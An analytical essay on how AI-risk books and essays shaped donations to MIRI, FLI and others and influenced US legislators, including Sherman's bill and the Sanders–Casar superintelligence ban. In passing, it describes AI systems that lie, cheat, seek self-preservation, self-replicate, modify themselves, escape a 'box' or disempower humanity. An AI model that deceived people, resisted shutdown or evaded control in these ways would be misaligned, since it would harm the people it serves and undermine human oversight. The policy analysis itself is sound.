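On 15 January 2015, five months after tweeting about *Superintelligence*, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Galef (2015) announced the pledge on the institute's website in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later added its own money, gives the same figure.

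Musk gave a reason in the announcement, reprinted by Siegel (2015) in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He pointed to "all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" and said he agreed with them. He meant the signatories of an open letter that followed FLI's conference in Puerto Rico earlier that month. Musk attended the conference, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which he already advised. The conference explains the date of the gift much better than a book he had recommended the previous August.

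The announcement also publicized the letter, so FLI had more reason to include a remark about researchers than one about Bostrom. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that Bostrom's views influenced Musk but doesn't say how he knows. Musk may have been more willing to give because of the book, but it was through the conference that he found something to fund.

FLI offered $6 million of the money in a first round and drew nearly 300 applications. Musk's terms allowed it to spend only $2 million a year over three years, which made it almost impossible to use the whole sum if any winning project lasted one or two years. Open Philanthropy put in $1,186,000 to fill the gaps, and 37 research groups shared about $7 million, as Fortune (2015) reported. Russell led one of the winning projects, and a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, led another. The University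 of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that Bostrom's institute and CSER received £1 million between them. The money reached Russell four years before *Human Compatible* was published and MIRI ten years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Musk gave more to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reports his 2026 testimony that he had provided $38 million of "essentially free funding". That is nearly four times his gift to FLI, but less than 4% of the $1 billion he had told the founders to announce in 2015. He also claimed to have provided all the initial funding, although Kahn lists Tallinn as another early backer. As the previous section showed, the founders' emails explain this money by fear of Google. If *Superintelligence* did prompt Musk's gifts, it led him to fund safety research and,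 on a larger scale, a company racing to build the technology, so the size of the gifts does not show whether he did what the author hoped.

### MIRI's fundraising after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In December 2025, three months after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, asking for $6 million. MIRI (2025) centered the appeal on the book, citing its place on the *New York Times* bestseller list and the millions of views for Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the donations received during the fundraiser and shortly afterwards.

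| Source of the money | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| About 155 returning donors | about $1.1 million | December 2025 |
| About 195 new donors | about $0.7 million | December 2025 |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | December 2025 |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | January 2026 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | Early 2026 |

The December drive reached $3.4 million, a little over half its target, and MIRI called it the strongest fundraiser in its history. The new donors seem the most likely to have been won over by the book. They gave 38% of the individual donations, or roughly $3,500 each, compared with $7,200 for a returning donor. Their donations come to about 4% of the $16.3 million in the table. The share due to the book could be larger, since the anonymous donor may have been new to MIRI and returning donors may have given more because of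 the book.

The book's effect could also be smaller. MIRI had run no fundraiser since 2019, so there is no recent figure to compare with, and ChatGPT had since made AI famous. Six years of AI news might have brought in 195 new donors without any book. Two other changes probably held donations down. MIRI had shifted its focus from technical research to public warning, which some old supporters may not have wanted to fund, and cryptocurrency prices, which had driven much of its past giving, were weak in late 2025.

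Individual donors gave 71% of their December total on or after Christmas Day and almost a third of it on 31 December, when the matching offer expired. They were responding to the deadline, whatever had first interested them in MIRI.

The book may also have helped MIRI raise money by showing that it could finish a project. MIRI (2025) posted a copy of its appeal for the effective altruism community, and a sceptical reader asked in the comments which of the institute's projects had succeeded. An employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk". A donor who gave because of that answer would have been influenced by the book without changing any belief about AI.

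MIRI states that the costs of producing and promoting the book "far exceeded any income". The authors wanted to raise an alarm, and had warned before publication that they would probably never earn anything from it. MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025, much as in other recent years, but the appeal does not give the book's share of that, so it does not show whether donations covered the loss.

MIRI's income for 2025 would also be a misleading measure of the book's effect, because it may include the largest instalment of a gift promised in 2021. According to MIRI (2021), a long-time supporter promised it $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025.

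The anonymous donor approached MIRI in January and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. By MIRI's count at the time, the drive was about $2.8 million short, so the shortfall probably determined the size of the gift. MIRI does not explain why the donor cared about its work.

### Moskovitz's $10 million

The largest of these gifts was Moskovitz's $10 million to MIRI, which would cover about fifteen months of spending at the rate MIRI plans for 2026. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and, with his wife Cari Tuna, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. His gift is also the hardest to explain. In its announcement, MIRI thanks him but gives no reason for the gift.

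Moskovitz's earlier remarks make the gift look like a change of direction. By the end of 2024, he had objected on the Effective Altruism Forum to the influence of "rationalists", the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and had written that he could control whether he fuelled the norms he disliked. A little over a year later, he gave a very large sum to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. The book came out in between and was MIRI's main project of the year, so it is a plausible reason for the change.

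Moskovitz's gift to MIRI may have other explanations. Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* mentions that he stepped down as chief executive of Asana, his software company, in 2025, which may have left him more time for philanthropy. MIRI had also changed, and a donor might dislike a community's manners but still want someone to campaign for a halt. The gift was not his first contact with the institute either. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) — Total Funding Raised* puts grants to MIRI from Open Philanthropy, which distributes his and Tuna's money, at about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, although the site rates its own total for MIRI as unverifiable.

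Moskovitz came closer to stating a motive in November 2026, when Anthropic, the AI company he had backed early on, sold shares to the public. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted the opening of a *New York Times* article in which he said that AI was "moving too fast" and that all the leading companies should "slow down and stop racing". Yudkowsky and Soares ask for something similar, but he said this months after the gift and mentioned no book in the quoted passage. The article also reports that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, which suggests some unease about the company well before the book appeared. The book may have made MIRI look like a better place for his money, but there is no good evidence that it caused his worry.

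### Jaan Tallinn and the essays

Tallinn's case is much clearer, though it involved online writing rather than a book. In 2007, two years after eBay bought Skype and he cashed in his shares, he found Yudkowsky's online essay *Staring into the Singularity*. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, he then wrote a program to collect more than 1,000 of Yudkowsky's articles and blog posts, put them in order and format them for his phone. He spent most of a year reading them.

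When Tallinn had finished, he emailed Yudkowsky to say that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They met in California and talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to Yudkowsky's institute, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000. He had also put nearly $200,000 into founding CSER and given Bostrom's institute more than $310,000.

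This is unusually good evidence of a direct effect. The email was written at the time, so the story does not depend only on Tallinn's memory, and the first gift came straight after a meeting about the essays. Tallinn was looking for something to do and liked this kind of argument, so he was easier to convince than most readers. But nothing in the account suggests that he had worried about AI before.

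Kahn instead writes that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns". If the dates in *Popular Science* are right, that cannot be true, because Tallinn met Yudkowsky in about 2009 and DeepMind started in 2010. The investment may have made the danger feel closer to Tallinn.

Tallinn's conversion probably had more effect than his later praise for Christian's book, because FLI, which he helped to found, organised the conference that preceded Musk's gift. Some of Yudkowsky's influence on donors therefore came from free essays, long before he had a book on sale.

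### How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he met Tuna and Moskovitz through GiveWell and began helping them give away their fortune. In 2016 he published an explanation of why Open Philanthropy had begun to fund work on AI risk. He wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that his own shift from sceptic to advocate had been "a major factor". The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky has joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

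The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes the shift step by step. Karnofsky first heard the argument about AI risk in 2007. He found it interesting, but hardly any computer scientists endorsed it, and he assumed that experts had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess at the missing objection was that engineers could build tools, which work out answers and leave people to act on them, instead of agents, which pursue goals on their own. Much of the danger might then never arise. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute that relied partly on this point.

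He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete objections. By June 2014 he guessed that people were neglecting the problem "despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now". If that was right, he hoped to make it a priority.

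Karnofsky says his "most dramatic update" came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". The critics did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

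So the book changed Karnofsky's mind about the experts. He had known its argument for seven years, but in 2014 he learned that they had no devastating reply to it. This influence was closer to the diffuse route than the direct one, even though he had looked through the book himself. Musk's tweet was among the most conspicuous praise the book received, so it may have helped persuade Karnofsky, although he does not name the public figures he had in mind.

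His 2012 critique records his starting point, so his case is better evidence of the book's influence than anything Musk or Gates has said about it. The note from June 2014 shows how far his views had moved before publication. He also credits the Puerto Rico conference, which he calls "another major update", along with progress in deep learning, better management at MIRI and his growing respect for effective altruists. He would quite likely have reached the same view without the book, but later.

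Karnofsky worried that the reception of Bostrom's book and Musk's $10 million meant that AI safety no longer needed his foundation's money, but examining FLI's applicants during 2015 helped to persuade him that it still did. The following year the foundation gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley, bringing its total for AI risk to about $7.5 million, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The reception of Bostrom's book thus helped to fund research that Russell and Christian later described in their own books.

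### What the timing of a gift can prove

Dates can rule out a book as the cause of a gift. Tallinn was giving years before Bostrom, Russell or Christian published the books that worried readers now cite, so those books cannot explain his first donation. Dates are much less useful for showing that a book did prompt a gift, because several possible causes can fall within a short period, as they did for Musk and Gates. The delay between reading and giving is also unknown, and could be as long as the four years between Bengio's reading of Russell and his public warning.

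Comparison with other charities would help. If new donors made up a similar share of giving to other AI safety groups in December 2025, general alarm about AI or the end of the tax year would be enough to explain MIRI's 195 new donors. If MIRI's share was much higher, the book and its publicity would be the most likely reason. MIRI could also ask its new donors how they heard of it.

Even a funder with full access to the facts can only roughly estimate what would have happened without its grant. Open Philanthropy considered this question for the $1,186,000 it gave FLI in 2015. It had read the applications, talked to applicants and sat in on the final selection. It judged that the extra projects its grant funded would very probably have got nothing from that competition, but that some would have found money elsewhere, though it could not say which.

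## How the authors of If Anyone Builds It tried to reach officials

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* partly for people in government. A July 2025 MIRI newsletter of the same title calls the book the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". That year MIRI sent out advance copies, collected endorsements, ran a pre-order drive and met members of Congress. Nearly everything known about this campaign comes from MIRI and its staff, who wanted it to succeed, but they also reported refusals, which makes their accounts more useful than ordinary publicity.

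### Meetings before the book

Soares began talking to elected officials in mid-2023. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, he describes a dinner at which some guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that he had a worse fear, that AI might improve itself into a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity, possibly within three years. Soares does not name him. The dinner took place before the book came out, so the official probably reached his view without it.

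MIRI also had access to Congress well before 2025. In *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, thanked four senators, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, for inviting him to a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". Later meetings between MIRI and members of Congress are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the book gave MIRI access.

Soares's private meetings in Washington helped bring about the book. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls noticing that his message was working in those meetings and telling Yudkowsky that the time was ripe. He hoped that a successful book and a media tour would push the subject into the mainstream. Some of the officials who later praised the book may have been the ones whose interest encouraged him to write it.

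Soares had also argued with friends who helped draft SB 1047 about how to talk to politicians, and had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction. The California bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He reasoned that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians took the bill for an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors. He concedes that the events fit both explanations.

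The bluntly titled book was a new test of Soares's theory. As it gathered endorsements, the drafter told him that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the drafter's idea of what respectable people would say in public. Soares also reports the drafter's reasonable caveat that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

### Pre-orders, the launch and Washington

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication, and asked readers to order it early. *Eliezer and I wrote a book* explains that bestseller lists count pre-orders as first-week sales, and that publishers use them to decide how many copies to print, which affects how prominently shops display the book. His publisher told him that 10,000 pre-orders would give it a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be "a big deal". He also asked readers to put him in touch with any famous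 friends, preferably before 30 May, while there was still time to print an endorsement on the cover.

A second appeal came in August from peterbarnett (2025), a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* names policymakers among the people who should read the book. He advised that American pre-orders counted most and that bestseller lists could penalise orders of more than about 50 copies. He thought about ten was fine if people would actually read them.

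Officials have no particular reason to care about a book's sales rank, but Soares expected the bestseller list to help indirectly, by influencing whether the subject caught national attention. The book did make the list, and other people then used its rank as a credential. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Brad Sherman's announcement of his bill, refers to "the recent best-selling book".

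MIRI timed a draft AI treaty to appear on the book's website when the book came out on 16 September, so officials convinced by the argument could see what the authors wanted governments to sign. MIRI reported in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* that Soares had already appeared on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former chief strategist to President Trump. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, also interviewed him about the book.

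Ten days after publication, Soares spoke at a Washington branch of the bookshop Politics and Prose. The listing, *Nate Soares — If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advertised a conversation with Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy expert who had worked in the Obama White House and had already endorsed the book. Admission was free and the shop took no reservations. It is unclear how many officials attended.

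### The former officials who endorsed it

The campaign's most striking success was its list of endorsements from people who had held senior posts in government.

| Endorser | Former post | What the endorsement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Bernanke | Chairman of the Federal Reserve | Recommends the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose" |
| Jack Shanahan | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Doubts extinction but favours precautions |
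| Jon Wolfsthal | National security aide to President Obama | Finds the case for near-certain annihilation compelling and wants governments to act |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Says the issue demands attention |
| R.P. Eddy | Director, National Security Council | Calls for "guardrails" |
| Fiona Hill | Senior director, National Security Council | Praises the book as a plea to step back from "self-annihilation" |
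| Emma Sky | Political adviser to the commander of US forces in Iraq | Calls it essential reading |

All seven had left these posts. Wolfsthal is the closest to an exception, because the State Department appointed him to an advisory board in 2022, but such boards only give advice. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones because they don't answer to voters or superiors. Their support may lead their successors to take the book more seriously, but they no longer make the government decisions it recommends.

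Shanahan's endorsement is the most informative because he disagrees with the book's main claim. He writes that he is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but allows that this view "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". Given the speed of AI progress, he sees "no better time to take prudent steps to guard against worst-case outcomes", and he thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails "deserve serious consideration". A retired general could have written something blander as a favour, so his words suggest that he read the argument and weighed it. They do not suggest that it changed his mind, and he does not say whether he favoured precautions before he read it.

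Spaulding also qualified her endorsement. In the version that MIRI circulated in June 2025, she wrote that readers did not have to agree with the book's predictions or prescriptions to find it thought-provoking. The praise page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prints only her sentence about the issue demanding attention, though the site prints Shanahan's doubts in full. Publishers routinely shorten endorsements, but someone who sees only the website would think her views were closer to the authors' than they were.

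### Are the endorsements filtered evidence?

When MIRI announced the first endorsements, some readers objected online that they proved very little. One critic argued that MIRI had used its connections to send the book to famous people and had published the favourable replies. Unless MIRI had sent the book to sceptics, the critic argued, the praise was filtered evidence, meaning evidence selected because it points one way.

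Another reader compared the endorsements to job references, which employers find useful even though the applicant chooses who gives them. The critic replied that an applicant can choose only from a few former managers who know their work, while a publicist can approach a huge number of people, most of whom can't easily judge whether a book about AI is correct. The critic conceded that having no endorsements at all would have been informative, so the ones MIRI obtained must count for a little.

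The number of people asked for an endorsement matters a great deal. Suppose that one prominent person in 100 would praise any serious-looking book on a frightening subject. A publicist who wrote to 1,000 prominent people could expect about ten endorsements, while one who wrote to seven would most likely get none. Readers who see only the endorsements cannot tell how many people were asked.

MIRI answered that its list was short. An employee wrote that, apart from known allies such as Tegmark, MIRI had mostly chosen people whose endorsement would help, without knowing whether they would like the book. The employee had expected Bernanke, Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree with it and had heard few negative reactions, though some people who never answered might have disliked it.

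Soares wrote in his essay that cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey brought few replies, and that most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. But he thought MIRI had approached only seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement and one had no time. MIRI later published six endorsements from this group, which fits his count.

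This answers the critic, at least for national security. If half of all such people would have endorsed the book, seven chosen at random would produce six or more endorsements only one time in 16. But MIRI did not choose them at random. The employee had expected Eddy, for one, to agree with the book. The count also comes from Soares's memory, and he admits that MIRI's table of all its attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". Nobody can calculate a success rate for people outside this small group.

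Personal connections made a large difference. Soares reports that almost everyone MIRI reached through even a distant acquaintance responded with interest, and most gave a solid endorsement. One MIRI employee gave an advance copy to a childhood friend, who is the son of a prominent economist, and the friend recommended the book to Bernanke. People tend to be more generous to a book that comes from a friend, so these replies are a poor guide to what a stranger in government would think of it.

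There was also disagreement, largely among the book's supporters, about what the endorsements showed. Soares took them as a sign that people were ready to hear about AI danger. Another supporter pointed out that people working on AI safety had sought such endorsements for years and failed, which suggests that opinion had moved. But the employee who found the route to Bernanke guessed that the book would have won roughly the same endorsements in 2021, and maybe even in 2016, because it was persuasive to a general audience. If so, the endorsements are evidence of the book's quality and only weak evidence of a change in Washington. MIRI never sought endorsements for an equally good book in 2021, so the endorsements alone cannot show which explanation is right.

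The endorsements are also poor evidence that anyone changed their mind. One AI safety researcher predicted before publication that the book would persuade almost no sceptic who had already expressed a view. A MIRI employee offered Shanahan as a counterexample, but Shanahan's own words fit the prediction at least as well. A longtime reader of the computer security expert Bruce Schneier's blog said Schneier had seemed scornful of worries about extinction. Schneier's endorsement praises a "sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI", which he could have written without changing his view.

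### A copy for every congressional office

During MIRI's pre-order drive, one supporter reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had recently delivered its own new book to all 535 members of Congress, and suggested that MIRI consider something similar. The supporter thought that people in Washington, even junior staff, spent less time online than the technology workers MIRI usually reached.

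Another participant replied that such deliveries are very common in Washington and that many of the copies end up in charity shops or street-side book-sharing boxes. This person owned a delivered copy of a book by a senior figure at Microsoft, with the letter to the congressman still inside. One person's experience doesn't show what share of copies staff read or keep, but it does show why the number of copies delivered is almost useless as a measure of influence.

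Organisers of these deliveries tend to be more positive. *The Nuclear Threat Reduction Community Delivers* (2025), by Ploughshares, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes how nearly 30 people from more than ten organisations took signed copies of Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* to every member of Congress that March. Ploughshares reports that offices in both parties were "eager to receive" the material. The campaigners also offered to answer questions and asked supporters to write to their representatives, urging them to read the book and act. Those extra steps may matter more than the book, because a letter from a voter gives an office a reason to respond. But Ploughshares wrote its account within weeks of the deliveries and doesn't report that any office had read the book or acted on it.

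MIRI does not mention a delivery of this kind in its accounts of the campaign. It had few advance copies and gave them to people it had chosen. Mass delivery would also have fitted badly with the pre-order drive, since 535 copies is more than ten times the order size that peterbarnett said could draw a penalty. MIRI could have avoided this problem by waiting until after the first week.

### What members of Congress said in private

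In June 2025, MIRI's Bourgon wrote that many of the members of Congress, executive branch officials and staff he had spoken to in recent weeks had declined to comment publicly on the book, often despite praising it in private. Soares wrote the same month that none of the members of Congress who had praised it privately would yet endorse it publicly. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI reported that various members had told it that the book "had a valuable impact on their thinking". MIRI did not name the officials in any of these statements.

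The second claim is stronger, because a reader who says a book affected their thinking is expressing more than approval. But the public has only a secondhand report of it, from an organisation that was using the book to raise money. Politicians are also used to being pleasant to visitors. Soares writes in his essay that people sometimes tell him officials are probably just saying what they think their supporters want to hear. His evidence against this is mostly what was said at private dinners, which he is not free to share in full.

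There are still reasons to believe MIRI. It volunteered that most elected officials declined to comment, which it probably would not have done if it were inventing praise. In December it also said that it "remains to be seen how much this translates into action". Elected officials could have good reasons to keep quiet about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, even if they found it convincing. Most likely, some members did say these things and at least a few meant them. How much their thinking changed, and from what starting point, is unknown.

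Members of Congress were already paying more attention to the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023. The book's supplement lists what politicians said about superintelligence in the summer of 2025, before publication. A member who thanked MIRI that autumn might have been moving toward the same view anyway.

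Other campaigners have persuaded lawmakers to go on the record. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, won the signatures of 125 British parliamentarians in less than a year and a half, almost entirely by contacting them cold. The statement they signed calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and supports specialised AI. Signing it is much easier than endorsing Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt. The comparison suggests that lawmakers' silence about the book may be due as much to its title and demands as to reluctance to discuss the danger.

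Soares also says that Vice President J.D. Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress available free online. Shortly afterwards, an interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem.

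MIRI kept building on the book in Washington. By December 2025, according to MIRI, it was spending more and more time with policymakers there and had hired Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the National Security Council. The book's endorsements also became part of its authors' credentials. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), a notice for a March talk, cites them along with mentions of the book in Congress and the House of Lords, and credits the book with "a significant impact on the policy conversation around AI". Endorsements can therefore look like evidence of influence even when no official has made a new decision.

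The earliest reported responses from named members of Congress date from early 2026. MIRI (2026) reports that Sherman held up the book at a hearing in January, and that Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. In September, Sanders announced a plan to outlaw superintelligence (Sen. Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He also gave the best evidence of how little had changed among his colleagues by the spring. In a livestream on 30 April, more than seven months after the book came out, he said of the Senate that "there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat" (quoted in MIRI's *Announcing*, 2026). He was trying to shame Congress into acting, so he may have exaggerated, but a sitting senator would probably have noticed a serious debate.

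## Bills, hearings and the parliamentary record

In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem it raises, and said the title told the whole story. Sherman has also written a bill on the subject with help from one of the book's authors, the clearest link between a sitting lawmaker and one of these books.

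### Sherman's bill

In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Sherman's office says the bill addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than the use of AI as a human tool. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out how to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication, and how to stop them from developing these traits or setting their own goals. The office's description mentions no restrictions on what companies may build.

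Sherman's argument is largely about money. He writes that society is spending trillions of dollars to make AI more powerful, that Silicon Valley's billionaires have no interest in paying to keep it from becoming ambitious, and that the government should therefore start spending "a few million". He also claims that virtually nothing is being done about truly catastrophic risks. That is an exaggeration, since 37 research groups shared money from Musk and Open Philanthropy as early as 2015, and the AI companies employ their own safety researchers. But he is right that the sums are small compared with the cost of building the systems.

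Sherman writes that the book's title summarises the risk, and that he developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares. His account of the consultation is better evidence of influence than anything MIRI has reported about its private meetings, because it comes from the legislator and names a person and a bill. But Sherman's office does not say what Soares suggested or whether Sherman took his advice, and the text of the bill suggests that Sherman took little of it.

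Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Sherman recalls that Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, and says that the pause did not happen, "nor is any future pause likely". So Soares helped with a bill whose sponsor thinks his main demand is unlikely to be met. The bill also fits badly with Soares's theory of how to persuade politicians. He complained that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for as little as California's SB 1047 did. The same complaint applies to this bill, which asks for a few million dollars for research. Soares may have thought that a small bill from a friendly congressman was better than none.

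The book also describes the danger differently from Sherman. Self-awareness comes first on his list, but the book's argument does not depend on it. In the book's sense, a chess program can want things without being self-aware, so a test for self-awareness could clear a system that is deadly by the book's account. The rest of Sherman's list, which includes self-preservation, self-replication and independent goals, is closer to the book's view. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that interviewed Soares, lists similar topics, including unintended motivations buried deep in an AI and the danger that AI systems might try to preserve and propagate themselves.

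It would be natural to credit Soares for that overlap. Sherman's earlier speeches make this doubtful.

### A congressman who was already worried

In *Engineered Intelligence*, a keynote address to a healthcare technology conference, Sherman (2007) called creating intelligence beyond that of a human being an issue "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He had experience with proliferation from chairing the House subcommittee on nonproliferation. His office published the text with a note that it was updated in October 2013, and a footnote cites a 2008 article, so some of the wording may be later than the speech. Even the 2013 version predates *Superintelligence* by a year and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by about twelve years.

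Sherman had already made much of Bostrom's argument in plain language. He expected intelligent computers to help build more intelligent ones, in "a positive feedback loop". He rejected the reply that a malevolent computer would be harmless if kept in a box, because some human would sell it a pair of hands for a good stock tip. He took comfort in the thought that an intelligent or even self-aware machine need not be ambitious. By ambition he meant a survival instinct, a desire to change the environment to survive, and usually a desire to spread. He said his washing machine did not care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop computers that were as useful as possible while avoiding self-awareness, "or at least ambition".

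The bill's list of traits follows the definition Sherman was already using. Its comparison with the Neanderthals, who fared badly after a more intelligent species arrived, also comes almost word for word from the speech.

| | Sherman's speech (2007, updated 2013) | Sherman's bill | *If Anyone Builds It* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might surpass people | Computers, engineered animals or enhanced humans | AI | AI |
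| What makes it dangerous | Ambition, which a machine may lack | Self-awareness, ambition and goals of its own | Wants that its trainers did not intend |
| How it would arrive | Gradually, with decades to prepare | Within a few years, on some forecasts | With a sharp break between systems people can test and one that can kill them |
| What to do | Avoid ambition in machines, then "pause and decide" | Fund research | Halt development by treaty |

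Sherman has moved away from the book's position in one respect. In the speech he was confident that people could enjoy the benefits of supercomputers and then pause to decide whether they wanted to create a new intelligent species. He now considers a pause unlikely. He also no longer worries that biologists might use human DNA to make huge, big-brained animals that could outscore people's grandchildren on the US law school entrance exam.

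Between the speech and the book, Sherman submitted nearly the same text as the speech to the House Science Committee, under the title *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman 2019). Of the 535 members of Congress, he was the one who waved the book at a hearing, and he had been giving its warning for eighteen years. This is a very clear case of selection, and counting him as a convert would credit the book with a belief he held before either author was known in Washington.

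The book could still have affected what Sherman did, even though he was already convinced of the risk. His 2007 speech mentions a request to DARPA but no legislation, and having a bestseller to point to may have helped him decide that the time was right for a bill. The book may also have brought him together with Soares. It could help a donor in a similar way, if the donor is worried and has money but no project to fund. When people in the AI safety community came across the speech after the hearing, some were astonished that Sherman had been in Congress all along without their noticing. One of them regretted that the community had mostly ruled out political work, though they knew that several AI safety organisations had contacted his office in recent years.

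### The Sanders–Casar bill

A second bill comes much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The Axios article *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

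*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It defines this as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would also pause work on less capable but still advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and obtain approval before release. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

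The ban is arguably broader than its name suggests. Its first definition would cover a system that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, though that is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

Casar also highlighted a ban on what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection is fair,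 since Sanders had told the Senate in February that AI "can lie" and "can cheat". Unless the final text sets a threshold for how much deception counts, the ban will cover products that hundreds of millions of people use.

The Sanders-Casar bill differs from the book's remedy mostly in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty, because a halt in one country would leave the others free to continue. Clearer Thinking's interview with MIRI's Bourgon covered chip tracking, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China. Sanders and Casar also want international agreements, and Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, but their American ban would take effect without waiting for one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the bill on this point in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026).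 He had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause lasting several years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. The bill would also let companies resume advanced work under supervision once the rules were in place, which Yudkowsky and Soares would not allow for any research that could lead to superintelligence.

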